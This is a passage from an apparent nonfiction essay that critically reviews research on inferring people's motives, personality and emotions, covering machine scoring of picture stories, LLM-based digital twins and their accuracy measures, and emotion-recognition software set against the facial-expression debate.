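Ring's data also allow a comparison with the standard for human trainees, who must reach 85 per cent agreement with the experts before they can code for research. The usual formula doubles the number of sentences that both coders scored for a motive, then divides by the sum of the two coders' totals for that motive. By that formula ELECTRA gets 87 per cent on achievement, 81 on power and 80 on affiliation, so it meets the standard only for achievement. The other models get between 62 and 75 per cent. Ring is comparing his own model with its rivals,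 and he too recommends that researchers evaluate the models independently.

All three models do worse on political speeches than on picture stories. In *Motivational Computing*, Ring says that ELECTRA also has difficulty with idiom and metaphor, although its training set had more than 350,000 sentences. He advises researchers to keep checking some of the scores by hand, especially on kinds of text that the model wasn't trained on. Anyone who screened job applicants' emails for a need for power would be using a model outside the conditions in which it works best.

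### Whether strangers can see the same motives

People often assume that they can sense hidden motives in a way that a machine can't. In *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, Bassler, Dufner and Denissen (2023) tested how much strangers can tell about a person's motives. They secretly filmed 119 students chatting with an experimenter at the end of a laboratory session, then asked the students for consent. Ten observers watched the recordings, which lasted about three minutes on average, and rated how strongly each student wanted closeness, success or influence. Other observers rated the students from the sound alone or the picture alone.

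The observers with both sound and picture did best. Their average ratings correlated with what the students said about their own motives at 0.20 for affiliation, 0.37 for power and 0.30 for achievement. The correlations with the story scores were 0.10, −0.02 and 0.20, in the same order. Of these three, only the one for achievement was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

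So these strangers could detect some of what people would have told them anyway, but almost nothing of what the stories measure. The observers never read the stories, and trained human coders do find the motives there, so the results don't show that models are better than people at this. An old friend or a therapist may notice more than a psychology student does in three minutes. But the results don't support the idea that people readily sense each other's implicit motives.

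Bassler and colleagues also measured implicit motives from facial reactions. They showed the students pictures such as a trophy, two children holding hands and Superman striking a pose, and used electrodes to record slight movements of the muscles involved in smiling and frowning. For affiliation, the observers' ratings correlated with this measure at 0.26, noticeably better than with the story scores. But the facial reactions correlated only weakly with the story scores, at 0.25 for affiliation, 0.09 for achievement and −0.06 for power, so if both are meant to measure the same unconscious motives, at least one does so poorly.

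### What the models have learned to measure

The models learned to score stories from human coders, so their validity depends mostly on the validity of the coding. Training on many coders' scores can average out individual mistakes, as the 85 per cent result suggests, but it can't correct an error in the coding manual that all the coders follow.

There is some evidence that the coding measures something real. Schultheiss and Pang describe a 1955 study in which people with high achievement scores did better at unscrambling words but weren't more likely to describe themselves in terms of achievement. In a 2002 study, such people did better on a task that required sustained attention but were no more likely to continue it when given the choice. Another experiment found that people with high power scores gestured more and spoke more fluently when they tried to persuade someone, but the content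 of their arguments was no different. In all these studies, the scores predicted things people do without much deliberation better than they predicted choices and self-descriptions.

The scores also correlate only weakly with what people report about themselves. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples with 6,151 participants and found an average correlation of 0.13 between story scores and self-reports. For power alone, the correlation was 0.04, not distinguishable from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss regard this as support for McClelland's view that people have two largely independent motivational systems. Thrash and Elliot (2002) had questioned whether the two kinds of motive are independent, because an earlier meta-analysis had found a significant correlation for achievement. But that correlation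 was only 0.09, so the dispute is about whether a very small overlap matters.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a motive is unconscious. People may know that they want power and prefer not to say so on a questionnaire. Köllner and Schultheiss expected the correlation to be lowest for power partly for this reason.

Measurement error is another possible cause. Scores from one person's different stories often disagree, with internal consistency typically between 0.20 and 0.50. Measurement error shrinks a correlation according to a standard formula:

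observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the stories have a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.8, even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.63, and a true correlation of 0.2 as about 0.13. Measurement error could therefore hide some overlap between the two, but probably not a close match.

Atkinson argued that internal consistency is the wrong standard. On his theory, writing about a motive partly satisfies it, as eating satisfies hunger, so someone with a strong need for power may write about power throughout one story and leave it out of the next. This argument could easily be used to excuse any inconsistent test, but it also implies that scores which vary more between stories should predict behaviour better. The psychologist David Reuman found this pattern in 1982.

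Schultheiss and Pang combined the available retest studies and estimated that a person's scores on two tests correlate at 0.71 when the tests are a day apart, 0.52 when they are a month apart and 0.37 when they are a year apart. The scores are therefore stable enough for research on groups, but far too unstable for deciding whether to hire or promote someone. Better software can't fix this, because much of the variation is in the stories people write.

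The scores are also very general. If the friend who keeps cancelling dinners wrote six stories, a model's scores might indicate a strong need for power. They could not show that she envies one particular couple, which is the kind of thing people usually mean by the subconscious.

### The Implicit Association Test

A low correlation with self-report doesn't prove that something is unconscious, as another measure, the Implicit Association Test, shows. In this test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, for example, they press the same key for Black faces and pleasant words, and in another the same key for Black faces and unpleasant words. Someone who is faster in the second round gets a score that indicates a bias against Black people. Many psychologists and diversity trainers presented the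 test as a way to reveal unconscious attitudes, partly because its scores correlate only weakly with what people say (0.24 on average in a meta-analysis that Köllner and Schultheiss cite).

Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their own results on five such tests about different social groups before taking them. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, with correlations typically above 0.5 within each person, and they were better than guesses based on how people in general would respond. Apparently the participants could notice their immediate reactions to the faces, even though on a questionnaire they would have given a considered opinion instead.

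The same may be true of implicit motives. Bassler and colleagues also asked the students how good they felt while looking at the trophy or the children holding hands. For affiliation, these ratings correlated with the story scores at 0.33, while the students' answers to ordinary motive questionnaires correlated with the story scores at 0.23. The difference is small and could be due to chance. A better test would have people predict which motive will dominate their own stories. If they could, a model that scored the stories correctly would be detecting something the writers could have reported themselves if asked the right question.

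The Implicit Association Test also shows that a test of unconscious bias can predict behaviour poorly. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Frederick Oswald and colleagues found that scores on versions about race and ethnicity correlated at only about 0.15 with measures of discrimination. By then, many people had taken the test online and been told about their hidden biases.

### Nick Chater's argument that there is nothing to find

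Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, thinks that people have no hidden motives for a test to measure. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) he argues that the brain makes up our thoughts, feelings and reasons as it goes along. In his view, we are making up a motive when we feel that we are looking inside ourselves and finding one.

One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Many of those who didn't notice gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although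 the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

Chater also discusses Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. If she had survived and someone had asked her why she did it, any answer would have been more fiction, because there are no facts about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks a real person's answer would be invented too, and that we seem like consistent characters because the brain bases each new improvisation on earlier ones.

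If Chater is right, neither machines nor people, including therapists and friends, can detect our hidden motives, so the supposed human advantage disappears. The best way to understand someone would be to know a lot about what they have said and done, and computers are good at storing that.

However, the photograph experiment shows only that people invent reasons for their choices. Something stable could still have guided those choices. The man might consistently prefer a certain kind of face without knowing it. The faces may also have been so similar in appeal that he had no real preference, in which case we can learn little from the result about choices that matter to people.

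The study by Morris and colleagues is harder for Chater to explain, because participants gave more accurate accounts of how they had chosen than observers who had seen the same choices. If the participants were only improvising, it isn't clear why their accounts would have been more accurate.

The story scores are partly compatible with Chater's view. In the Picture Story Exercise, people improvise stories, and the scores measure what keeps recurring in them. Chater could say that someone with a high power score has a habit of telling stories about influence, not a buried wish for it. But this habit also correlates with how she gestures when she argues, and it persists to some extent for years. It seems reasonable to call that a motive, even if it is nothing like a fully formed unconscious thought. Chater's argument counts much more strongly against the idea that the friend has a specific,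 repressed envy of the other couple, because that envy would be a thought of this kind.

### Decoding choices from brain scans

Researchers have also used brain scans, rather than stories or self-reports, to predict people's choices. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked 14 people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. A program could use patterns of brain activity to predict which button they would press up to seven seconds before they were aware of having decided. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In 2013 the group predicted whether people would choose to add or subtract two numbers with 59 per cent accuracy, about four seconds in advance. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) pointed out that people don't choose randomly, and showed that a program could do about as well using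 only a person's previous choices. The scans may therefore have picked up a slight leaning left over from earlier trials rather than a decision already made.

Newer systems can decode more detail. In 2025 Tomoyasu Horikawa used language models to turn brain scans into descriptions of short videos that people were watching. The descriptions could be used to pick out the right video from 100 about half the time. The same year, Erin Kunz and colleagues used electrodes implanted in four people with severe paralysis to decode sentences they imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. They could also detect some of the numbers that participants counted silently, even though they hadn't asked them to imagine speech. Such decoding seriously threatens privacy, but the participants could have reported everything it detected. The researchers trained these systems on brain activity recorded while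 they knew what the person was watching or trying to say. To train one to detect repressed wishes in the same way, they would need recordings from people whose repressed wishes they already knew.

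## Digital twins that predict how one person will answer

A prediction of someone's questionnaire answers is much easier to check than a guess about their repressed wishes. Several research groups now build digital twins, which are language models that receive one person's data and answer new questions as that person would. Companies already sell twins for market research. A good twin would have a lot of predictive understanding, but a program can get many of the friend's answers right just by knowing how most people, or most women her age, answer. To judge a twin, we need to know how much of its accuracy depends on information about her in particular.

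### Personality from Likes, diaries and posts

The idea that a computer might know people better than their friends do comes largely from a study of Facebook users. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Wu Youyou and Michal Kosinski, who later gave language models the false-belief task, got the idea when they watched *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Their colleague David Stillwell had created a Facebook app called myPersonality, whose users agreed to share their data.

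*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted their scores from their Facebook Likes, the pages and products they had endorsed. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for Facebook friends who filled in a questionnaire about the person. According to the University of Cambridge, only a spouse rivalled the model when it had enough Likes.

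A model of this kind predicts a person's traits from their resemblance to other people. If people who like a certain band tend to be extraverted, the model raises its estimate of extraversion for everyone who likes that band. A person's few hundred Likes may form a combination that no one else has, but the model still learned from other people what each Like indicates.

The comparison with friends also favoured the computer in one respect, because the standard was people's descriptions of themselves, and the researchers had fitted the model to that kind of description. A friend who correctly sees that you are less generous than you think would be scored as less accurate. Youyou and colleagues had a partial answer, because the computer's judgements also predicted things like substance use, physical health and political attitudes better than the friends' did. Predicting political attitudes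 is less impressive, since liking a politician's page largely reveals a person's politics.

Language models can now judge personality without being fitted to anyone's personality scores. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models the words of people who had either kept short video diaries or said aloud whatever came into their heads. The models' ratings agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings had in earlier research, or better. The average of all seven models' ratings agreed best. The models' ratings also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

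*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release, opens with the claim that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but says further down that the study didn't test this. The researchers didn't compare the models with the friends of the study's more than 160 participants. Those friends may have known the participants better or worse than the friends in earlier studies knew the participants in those studies.

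Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, got much poorer results from Facebook posts collected through myPersonality. The models read a user's posts and then answered a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user. Reading the posts didn't consistently improve the models' answers, and longer extracts didn't reliably help either. The models had particular trouble with people who scored very high or very low on a trait, often giving them scores near the middle.

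These models were old by the time the study appeared. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and the other two were versions of Gemma and Mistral. Posts written for an audience may also reveal less than a diary. The study is therefore weak evidence about current systems, but it illustrates a general problem. Most people score near the middle on most traits, so a model that predicts a middle score for everyone will rarely be far off.

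### How researchers build a twin

Researchers usually put the information they have about a person into the model's prompt, add a question that the person has answered separately, and instruct the model to reply as that person would. They then compare the model's answer with the person's. This method doesn't require any further training of the model.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked each person aloud about their life story, family, work and views on society, and made up follow-up questions based on the answers. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about a favourite trail. Participants said about 6,500 words on average. They then took the General Social Survey (a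 long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality inventory, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

In the first version of the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own after two weeks. People repeated roughly 80 per cent of their answers, so a twin that got 68 per cent of a person's answers right would score 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the figure covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. It doesn't show whether a spouse could tell the twin from the person in conversation.

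Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) objected in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that outsiders could not check how far the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. They ran a larger test with people who had already answered over 500 questions for a public dataset, Twin-2K-500. The questions covered topics including personality, reasoning and attitudes to money, and one person's record came to about 128,000 characters. The researchers invited these people to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. In all, 1,784 took part, and each person's twin answered the same questions.

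| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers made its predictions barely more accurate than giving it only facts such as age, sex, income and political party. The difference was 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. A model given no information about the person was nearly as accurate.

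### Why accuracy looks high

Peng and colleagues calculated accuracy by dividing the size of the error by the length of the scale:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

On a seven-point scale, the largest possible error is six points. If the person answers 5 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. A twin that always answers 4 is never off by more than three points, so its accuracy can't fall below 0.5. If people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7, its accuracy would average 0.71.

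Real answers usually cluster, which makes a constant guess score even higher. Suppose that out of ten people, three answer 4, four answer 5 and three answer 6. A twin that answers 5 for all of them is off by 0.6 points on average and has an accuracy of 0.90, even though it can't tell any of the ten apart.

Correlation calculated separately for each question is a better test of that ability, because it shows whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. By this measure the full record did help, raising the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. But the higher figure still accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

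### The four parts of an answer

People also contradict themselves, so no twin could predict every difference. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated what a twin could have predicted from what nobody could. They treat each answer as a sum:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average answer to a question. The person signal is how far a person's answers tend to be above or below average across all questions. The person-by-item signal is whatever else is stable about that person's answer to a particular question, and noise is the part that changes when they answer again.

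Suppose the friend who cancels dinners, her host and her brother each rate two things from 0 to 100: how much they enjoy dinner parties, and how much they enjoy talking about work. They do it twice, a month apart. These numbers are invented:

| Person and question | Two answers | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, dinner parties | 74, 66 | 60 | −5 | +15 | +4, −4 |
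| Friend, talking about work | 18, 22 | 40 | −5 | −15 | −2, +2 |
| Host, dinner parties | 56, 64 | 60 | +5 | −5 | −4, +4 |
| Host, talking about work | 50, 50 | 40 | +5 | +5 | 0, 0 |
| Brother, dinner parties | 50, 50 | 60 | 0 | −10 | 0, 0 |
| Brother, talking about work | 52, 48 | 40 | 0 | +10 | +2, −2 |

The friend's two answers about dinner parties average 70, which is 10 above that item's mean. Her answers about work average 20, which is 20 below that item's mean. Her person signal is the average of +10 and −20, which is −5. Her person-by-item signal is the difference that remains on each item, which is +15 for dinner parties and −15 for work.

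A twin that gave the item means, 60 and 40, for all three people would miss their first answers by 12 points on average, which is an accuracy of 0.88 with no information about any individual. If the twin also had the friend's person signal, it would lower its forecast for dinner parties from 60 to 55, further from the truth. It can get both of her answers right only if it captures that she loves company and dreads one topic, which the host would also need to know to understand why she stays away.

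In real data the noise doesn't cancel out so neatly, so Ahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the size of each part. They used 49 questions from Twin-2K-500, which participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the item means, 61.2 per cent was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise. Most of the stable part was person-by-item signal, which is specific to the person and the question. It made up 54.8 percentage points, and the person signal made up the other 6.4.

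The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal, so inconsistency in people's answers can't explain most of what the twins missed there.

Ahn and colleagues also found that predicting a person's answer from the average of other people's answers was more accurate than using the language model in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This is not a practical alternative to a twin, because a researcher with a new question wouldn't have those averages. But it means that a high accuracy score is not evidence that a twin has captured an individual. In a review of 77 papers, the team found six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate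 the average would have been.

The twins weren't entirely generic, however. In the data from the 19 studies, GPT-4.1 with a full record explained 4.44 per cent of the variation around the average answer to each item. When the researchers shuffled the predictions so that each person got somebody else's, the figure fell to 0.036 per cent at most, so the model had used information that fitted the right person better than a stranger. But with demographic facts alone it explained 2.19 per cent, so about half of this small amount reflected how people with similar demographics tend to answer.

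### Newer models, fine-tuning and a simpler method

A twin might fail because the record doesn't contain the relevant information, or because the model doesn't use it. To explore this, Ahn and colleagues applied ridge regression to the same records. This standard statistical method predicts an answer from a weighted sum of a person's other answers, and keeps the weights small to reduce the influence of chance patterns. It explained 9.00 per cent of the variation in the 19 studies and 15.35 per cent in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44 and 5.28 per cent for the language model.

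The comparison wasn't equal, because the regression was trained on other participants' answers to the question it was predicting and the language model wasn't. But it shows that the records held considerably more information than the twins extracted. Even the regression explained only a quarter of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500, so much of the rest may not be in the records at all, since even 500 questions can omit relevant topics.

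The newer models GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro explained between 2.19 and 3.44 per cent of the variation in the 19 studies, less than the older GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on people's answers to earlier questions, raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But the person-by-item signal they recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned how much people differ without learning which person would give which answer.

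*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. In one of its two tasks, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of people's answers exactly without personal data, and 53.1 per cent with a profile and the person's most relevant earlier answers. The best model reached 53.6 per cent. Twins did worst on subjective questions and on people with rare patterns of answers. Their weakness with unusual people matters if anyone uses twins to make decisions about people, because a person with unusual circumstances has the most to lose from being treated as typical.

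*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found the same weakness in newer open models. On 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, but most correlations across people on single questions were below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than chance.

### Better results with interviews and a newer model

Park and colleagues have since rerun their study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, with results that are the best reason for optimism. On the General Social Survey, always giving the most common answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time, and twins with only demographic facts did little better, at 60.4 per cent. Twins built from interviews reached 69.4 per cent, and twins that also had the person's other survey answers reached 72.8 per cent. When asked again, people matched their own answers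 79.5 per cent of the time. The best twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between the score for the most common answer and the rate at which people matched themselves.

By the measure used for the original 85 per cent, always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent, and the new twins score about 92 per cent.

Park and colleagues then tested whether the twins' answers were generic. They got generic answers by giving the model no information about the person, then compared each twin's answers with those and with the person's own. Twins based on demographics agreed with the generic answers 75 per cent of the time and with the person only 61 per cent. Twins based on interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic answers 64 per cent. They also agreed slightly more often with the person than with a prediction based on the person's demographic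 group.

The team has also partly answered the worry about overlap. They screened all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar. The interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being in full-time education probably has no supervisor at work. The model seems to rely on facts like this more than on the way people talk, since replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. This result gives little support to the idea that twins pick up hidden feelings from a person's choice of words.

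The subject matter probably explains much of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, work and family, which people discuss at length when they tell their life story. Many of the 19 studies asked about things that the records barely covered. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within one dataset. The twins recovered 13.4 of an estimated 55.7 percentage points of person-by-item signal on ten questions about support for government policies, but 0.4 of 49.7 on 29 other questions. Zhang and Ma found that twins given only the most relevant personality data did nearly as well as twins given all the data.

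In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a German household panel, using over 900 answers per person from a single year, and tested them on 183 questions that the twins hadn't seen. The best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. More information helped, though with diminishing returns, and the raw answers worked better than a written summary. Many household survey questions are about jobs, income and living arrangements, where one answer often implies another, so this result may not carry over to questions about taste or opinion.

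Fine-tuning also worked better for Park and colleagues than for Ahn's team. Park's team trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, which raised its score from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. When they trained it on demographics instead of interviews and surveys, it scored 62.2 per cent. This suggests that training helps when a model can learn how a particular kind of personal detail relates to a particular question.

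Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026. The authors designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Other academic researchers can apply for the participants' survey answers but not for the interviews, so nobody outside the team can yet repeat the most important part of the study.

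### Influences that people don't report

Twins did worst when Park and colleagues tested them on behaviour with money at stake. In the economic games, participants made decisions such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Twins with demographics had an error of 0.27 and twins with interviews and surveys 0.29, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Hours of self-description therefore did not improve the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values translate into behaviour when there is something to gain. If so, a twin is limited by how well its subject knows themselves.

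This also limits what a twin could reveal about the unconscious. As in Ickes's studies, researchers measure accuracy against what people report, so a twin that correctly detected the friend's hidden envy would score lower.

Still, influences that people don't notice can affect their answers, and a twin has to reproduce those effects to match them. In a classic experiment on anchoring, people see an arbitrary number before they estimate how many African countries there are, and the number pulls their estimates towards it. The twins that Zhang and Ma tested hardly reacted to the number and often gave the right answer, 54. Twins built on one model, Qwen 2.5 Max, answered 54 in 99.95 per cent of cases. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse a hypothetical vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but in Zhang and Ma's figures for five models, at most 9.4 per cent of the twins refused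 it.

These twins fail partly because their answers are too well informed and too well reasoned. Their answers differ most from people's when something affects a judgement without being a reason for it, as the position of the stockings affected Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. This weakness may not be permanent, since DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 such effects found in the human participants, while most of the models reproduced between five and seven. But reproducing an effect across a group is much easier than predicting which of its members will show it.

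## Software that infers emotion from faces and voices

Digital twins work from what people have said about themselves. Other software works from how people look and sound, which might seem better at catching what they leave out of a questionnaire, such as irritation they want to hide or haven't noticed. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues quote a 2018 Microsoft web page that advertised such software and described emotions such as anger and contempt as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". The European Union has since banned most emotion inference at work and in education, partly because of scientific doubts about such claims.

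### Training on other people's labels

Developers usually collect pictures or recordings of people, have raters label each one with an emotion, and train a model to predict the labels. For the *EmoS* dataset (2026), three annotators labeled each sample as anger, joy, sadness, fear, disgust, surprise or neutral. Some of the material comes from an older collection of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, so the people on screen are actors, and the labels don't record what they felt while filming.

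A model trained this way learns which faces and voices people call angry. If raters mistake a frown of concentration for anger, a model that makes the same mistake gets a higher test score, because the same kind of rater labeled the test material.

Raters also disagree with each other. *Beyond Text* (2026) measured their agreement on IEMOCAP, a widely used set of acted conversations, with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.28 on the name of the emotion and 0.68 on valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling seems). Raters apparently find it much easier to agree that someone is unhappy than to agree on whether he is sad, angry or afraid. *MELT* (2025) used GPT-4o instead of human raters to label its data, which takes the labels a step further from the speaker.

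How well current models match human raters depends on the material. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) used recordings of actors performing set emotions and reports a correlation of 0.83 between model ratings and average human ratings, after correcting for measurement error. That is higher than the estimated reliability of the human coders. On the more varied tasks of *MME-Emotion* (2025), every model scored below 40 per cent on recognition. None of these scores measures whether anybody felt the emotion.

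### The dispute over facial expressions

Raters' labels would be a good proxy for feelings if each emotion had its own recognisable facial expression. The American psychologist Paul Ekman is the best-known defender of that idea. In the 1960s he and Wallace Friesen began to study whether people everywhere connect the same expressions with anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

In one study, Ekman read short stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea and asked them to show the face they would make if the events had happened to them. American students then watched videos of nine of them and chose from six emotion words. They picked the intended word 73 per cent of the time for happiness, 68 for sadness, 51 for anger and 46 for disgust, but only 27 for surprise and 18 for fear, which is about what guessing would give.

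Later work in small-scale societies has given less support to the idea that facial expressions of emotion are recognised universally. Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, reliably interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face supposed to express fear as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal recognition in northern Tanzania.

Ekman's position, known as the basic-emotion view, holds that each emotion has a prototype, a typical set of facial movements around which real expressions vary. For anger, these are lowered brows, wide eyes and tight lips. Defenders explain larger departures by other processes, such as display rules, the social norms about which feelings to show. A furious waiter who smiles at a customer, for example, is following a display rule.

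Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, argue that faces and feelings are too loosely connected for anyone to infer one from the other. They rely on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. For anger, Lisa Feldman Barrett gives about 25 per cent in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, while Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35 per cent, counting partial scowls.

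Barrett and colleagues class as unknown how often a scowl means something other than anger, because most studies don't report how often people make a face when they don't feel the matching emotion. They note that people also scowl when they concentrate, and that a smile that raises the cheeks, long regarded as the mark of real happiness, may depend more on company. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight smiled this way, all while interacting with other people.

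People asked to pose an emotion make the predicted expression much more often than people who are feeling it. A system trained on posed pictures therefore learns what people believe about expressions, and those beliefs may be wrong.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is a later version of the meta-analysis. The emotion came with the complete predicted expression 13 per cent of the time, and with at least part of it 23 per cent of the time. The intensity of the feeling and that of the expression correlated at 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

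In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argued that it would have been larger if the meta-analysis had not omitted some relevant studies.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that facial expressions are related to feelings, but it accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in intensity. That may be enough for a psychologist testing a theory, but an employer can't use it to work out what a particular employee feels. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* similarly concludes that Barrett and Ekman each refute a view the other doesn't quite hold.

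Some defenders have also changed the theory. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, in *Keltner and Cordaro vs. Fridlund vs. Russell*, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch. Bownds (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, describes a study in which Alan Cowen and colleagues applied machine learning to six million videos from 144 countries. Certain expressions tended to occur in certain contexts, such as weddings or sports, and these associations were broadly similar across the world, which is evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary. But the software had learned to classify expressions from raters' labels, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt.

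### What a scowl is worth as evidence

Even software that detected every scowl would often be wrong about who is angry. Suppose that 30 per cent of angry people scowl, that 10 per cent of everyone else does, and that 5 per cent of the people in an office are angry at a given moment. The first figure lies between the two published estimates for anger, and the other two are invented for illustration.

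Of 1,000 employees, 50 are angry, and 15 of those scowl. Of the 950 who aren't angry, 95 scowl. The camera flags 110 people, and 15 of them are angry:

P(angry | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

The scowl is evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 5 to 14 per cent. But a manager who acted on the flags would be wrong roughly six times out of seven, and the camera would miss 35 of the 50 angry people.

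The same scowl can mean much more or much less in other settings:

| Setting (invented figures) | People who are angry | Angry people who scowl | Others who scowl | Chance that a scowler is angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| Complaints desk | 50% | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Exam hall | 5% | 30% | 40% | 4% |

Anger is already common at the complaints desk, so someone who scowls there is likely to be angry. In the exam hall, so many calm people scowl from concentration that someone who scowls is slightly *less* likely to be angry than someone picked at random from the hall.

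People use context this way themselves. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, raters judged photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The raters' judgements changed when they could read the scenario as well as see the face.

A second cue, such as a raised voice, would help. If raised voices are also three times as common among angry people, and are independent of scowling, someone in the office who does both has about a 32 per cent probability of being angry. In practice the two probably occur together for other reasons, such as hard work in a noisy room, so the real gain would be smaller. Software also misses some facial movements. According to Barrett and colleagues, it agreed with expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time on ideal laboratory pictures, but less than 83 per cent on everyday ones. Software has probably improved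 since 2019, but better detection of scowls would not change the figures in the table.

### Scores against what people say they felt

A model that uses words and tone of voice should do better than one that sees only a face. Researchers have to compare its answers with what the speakers themselves report to find out whether it detects feelings. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) makes this comparison for models that work from either the sound of a recording or its transcript.

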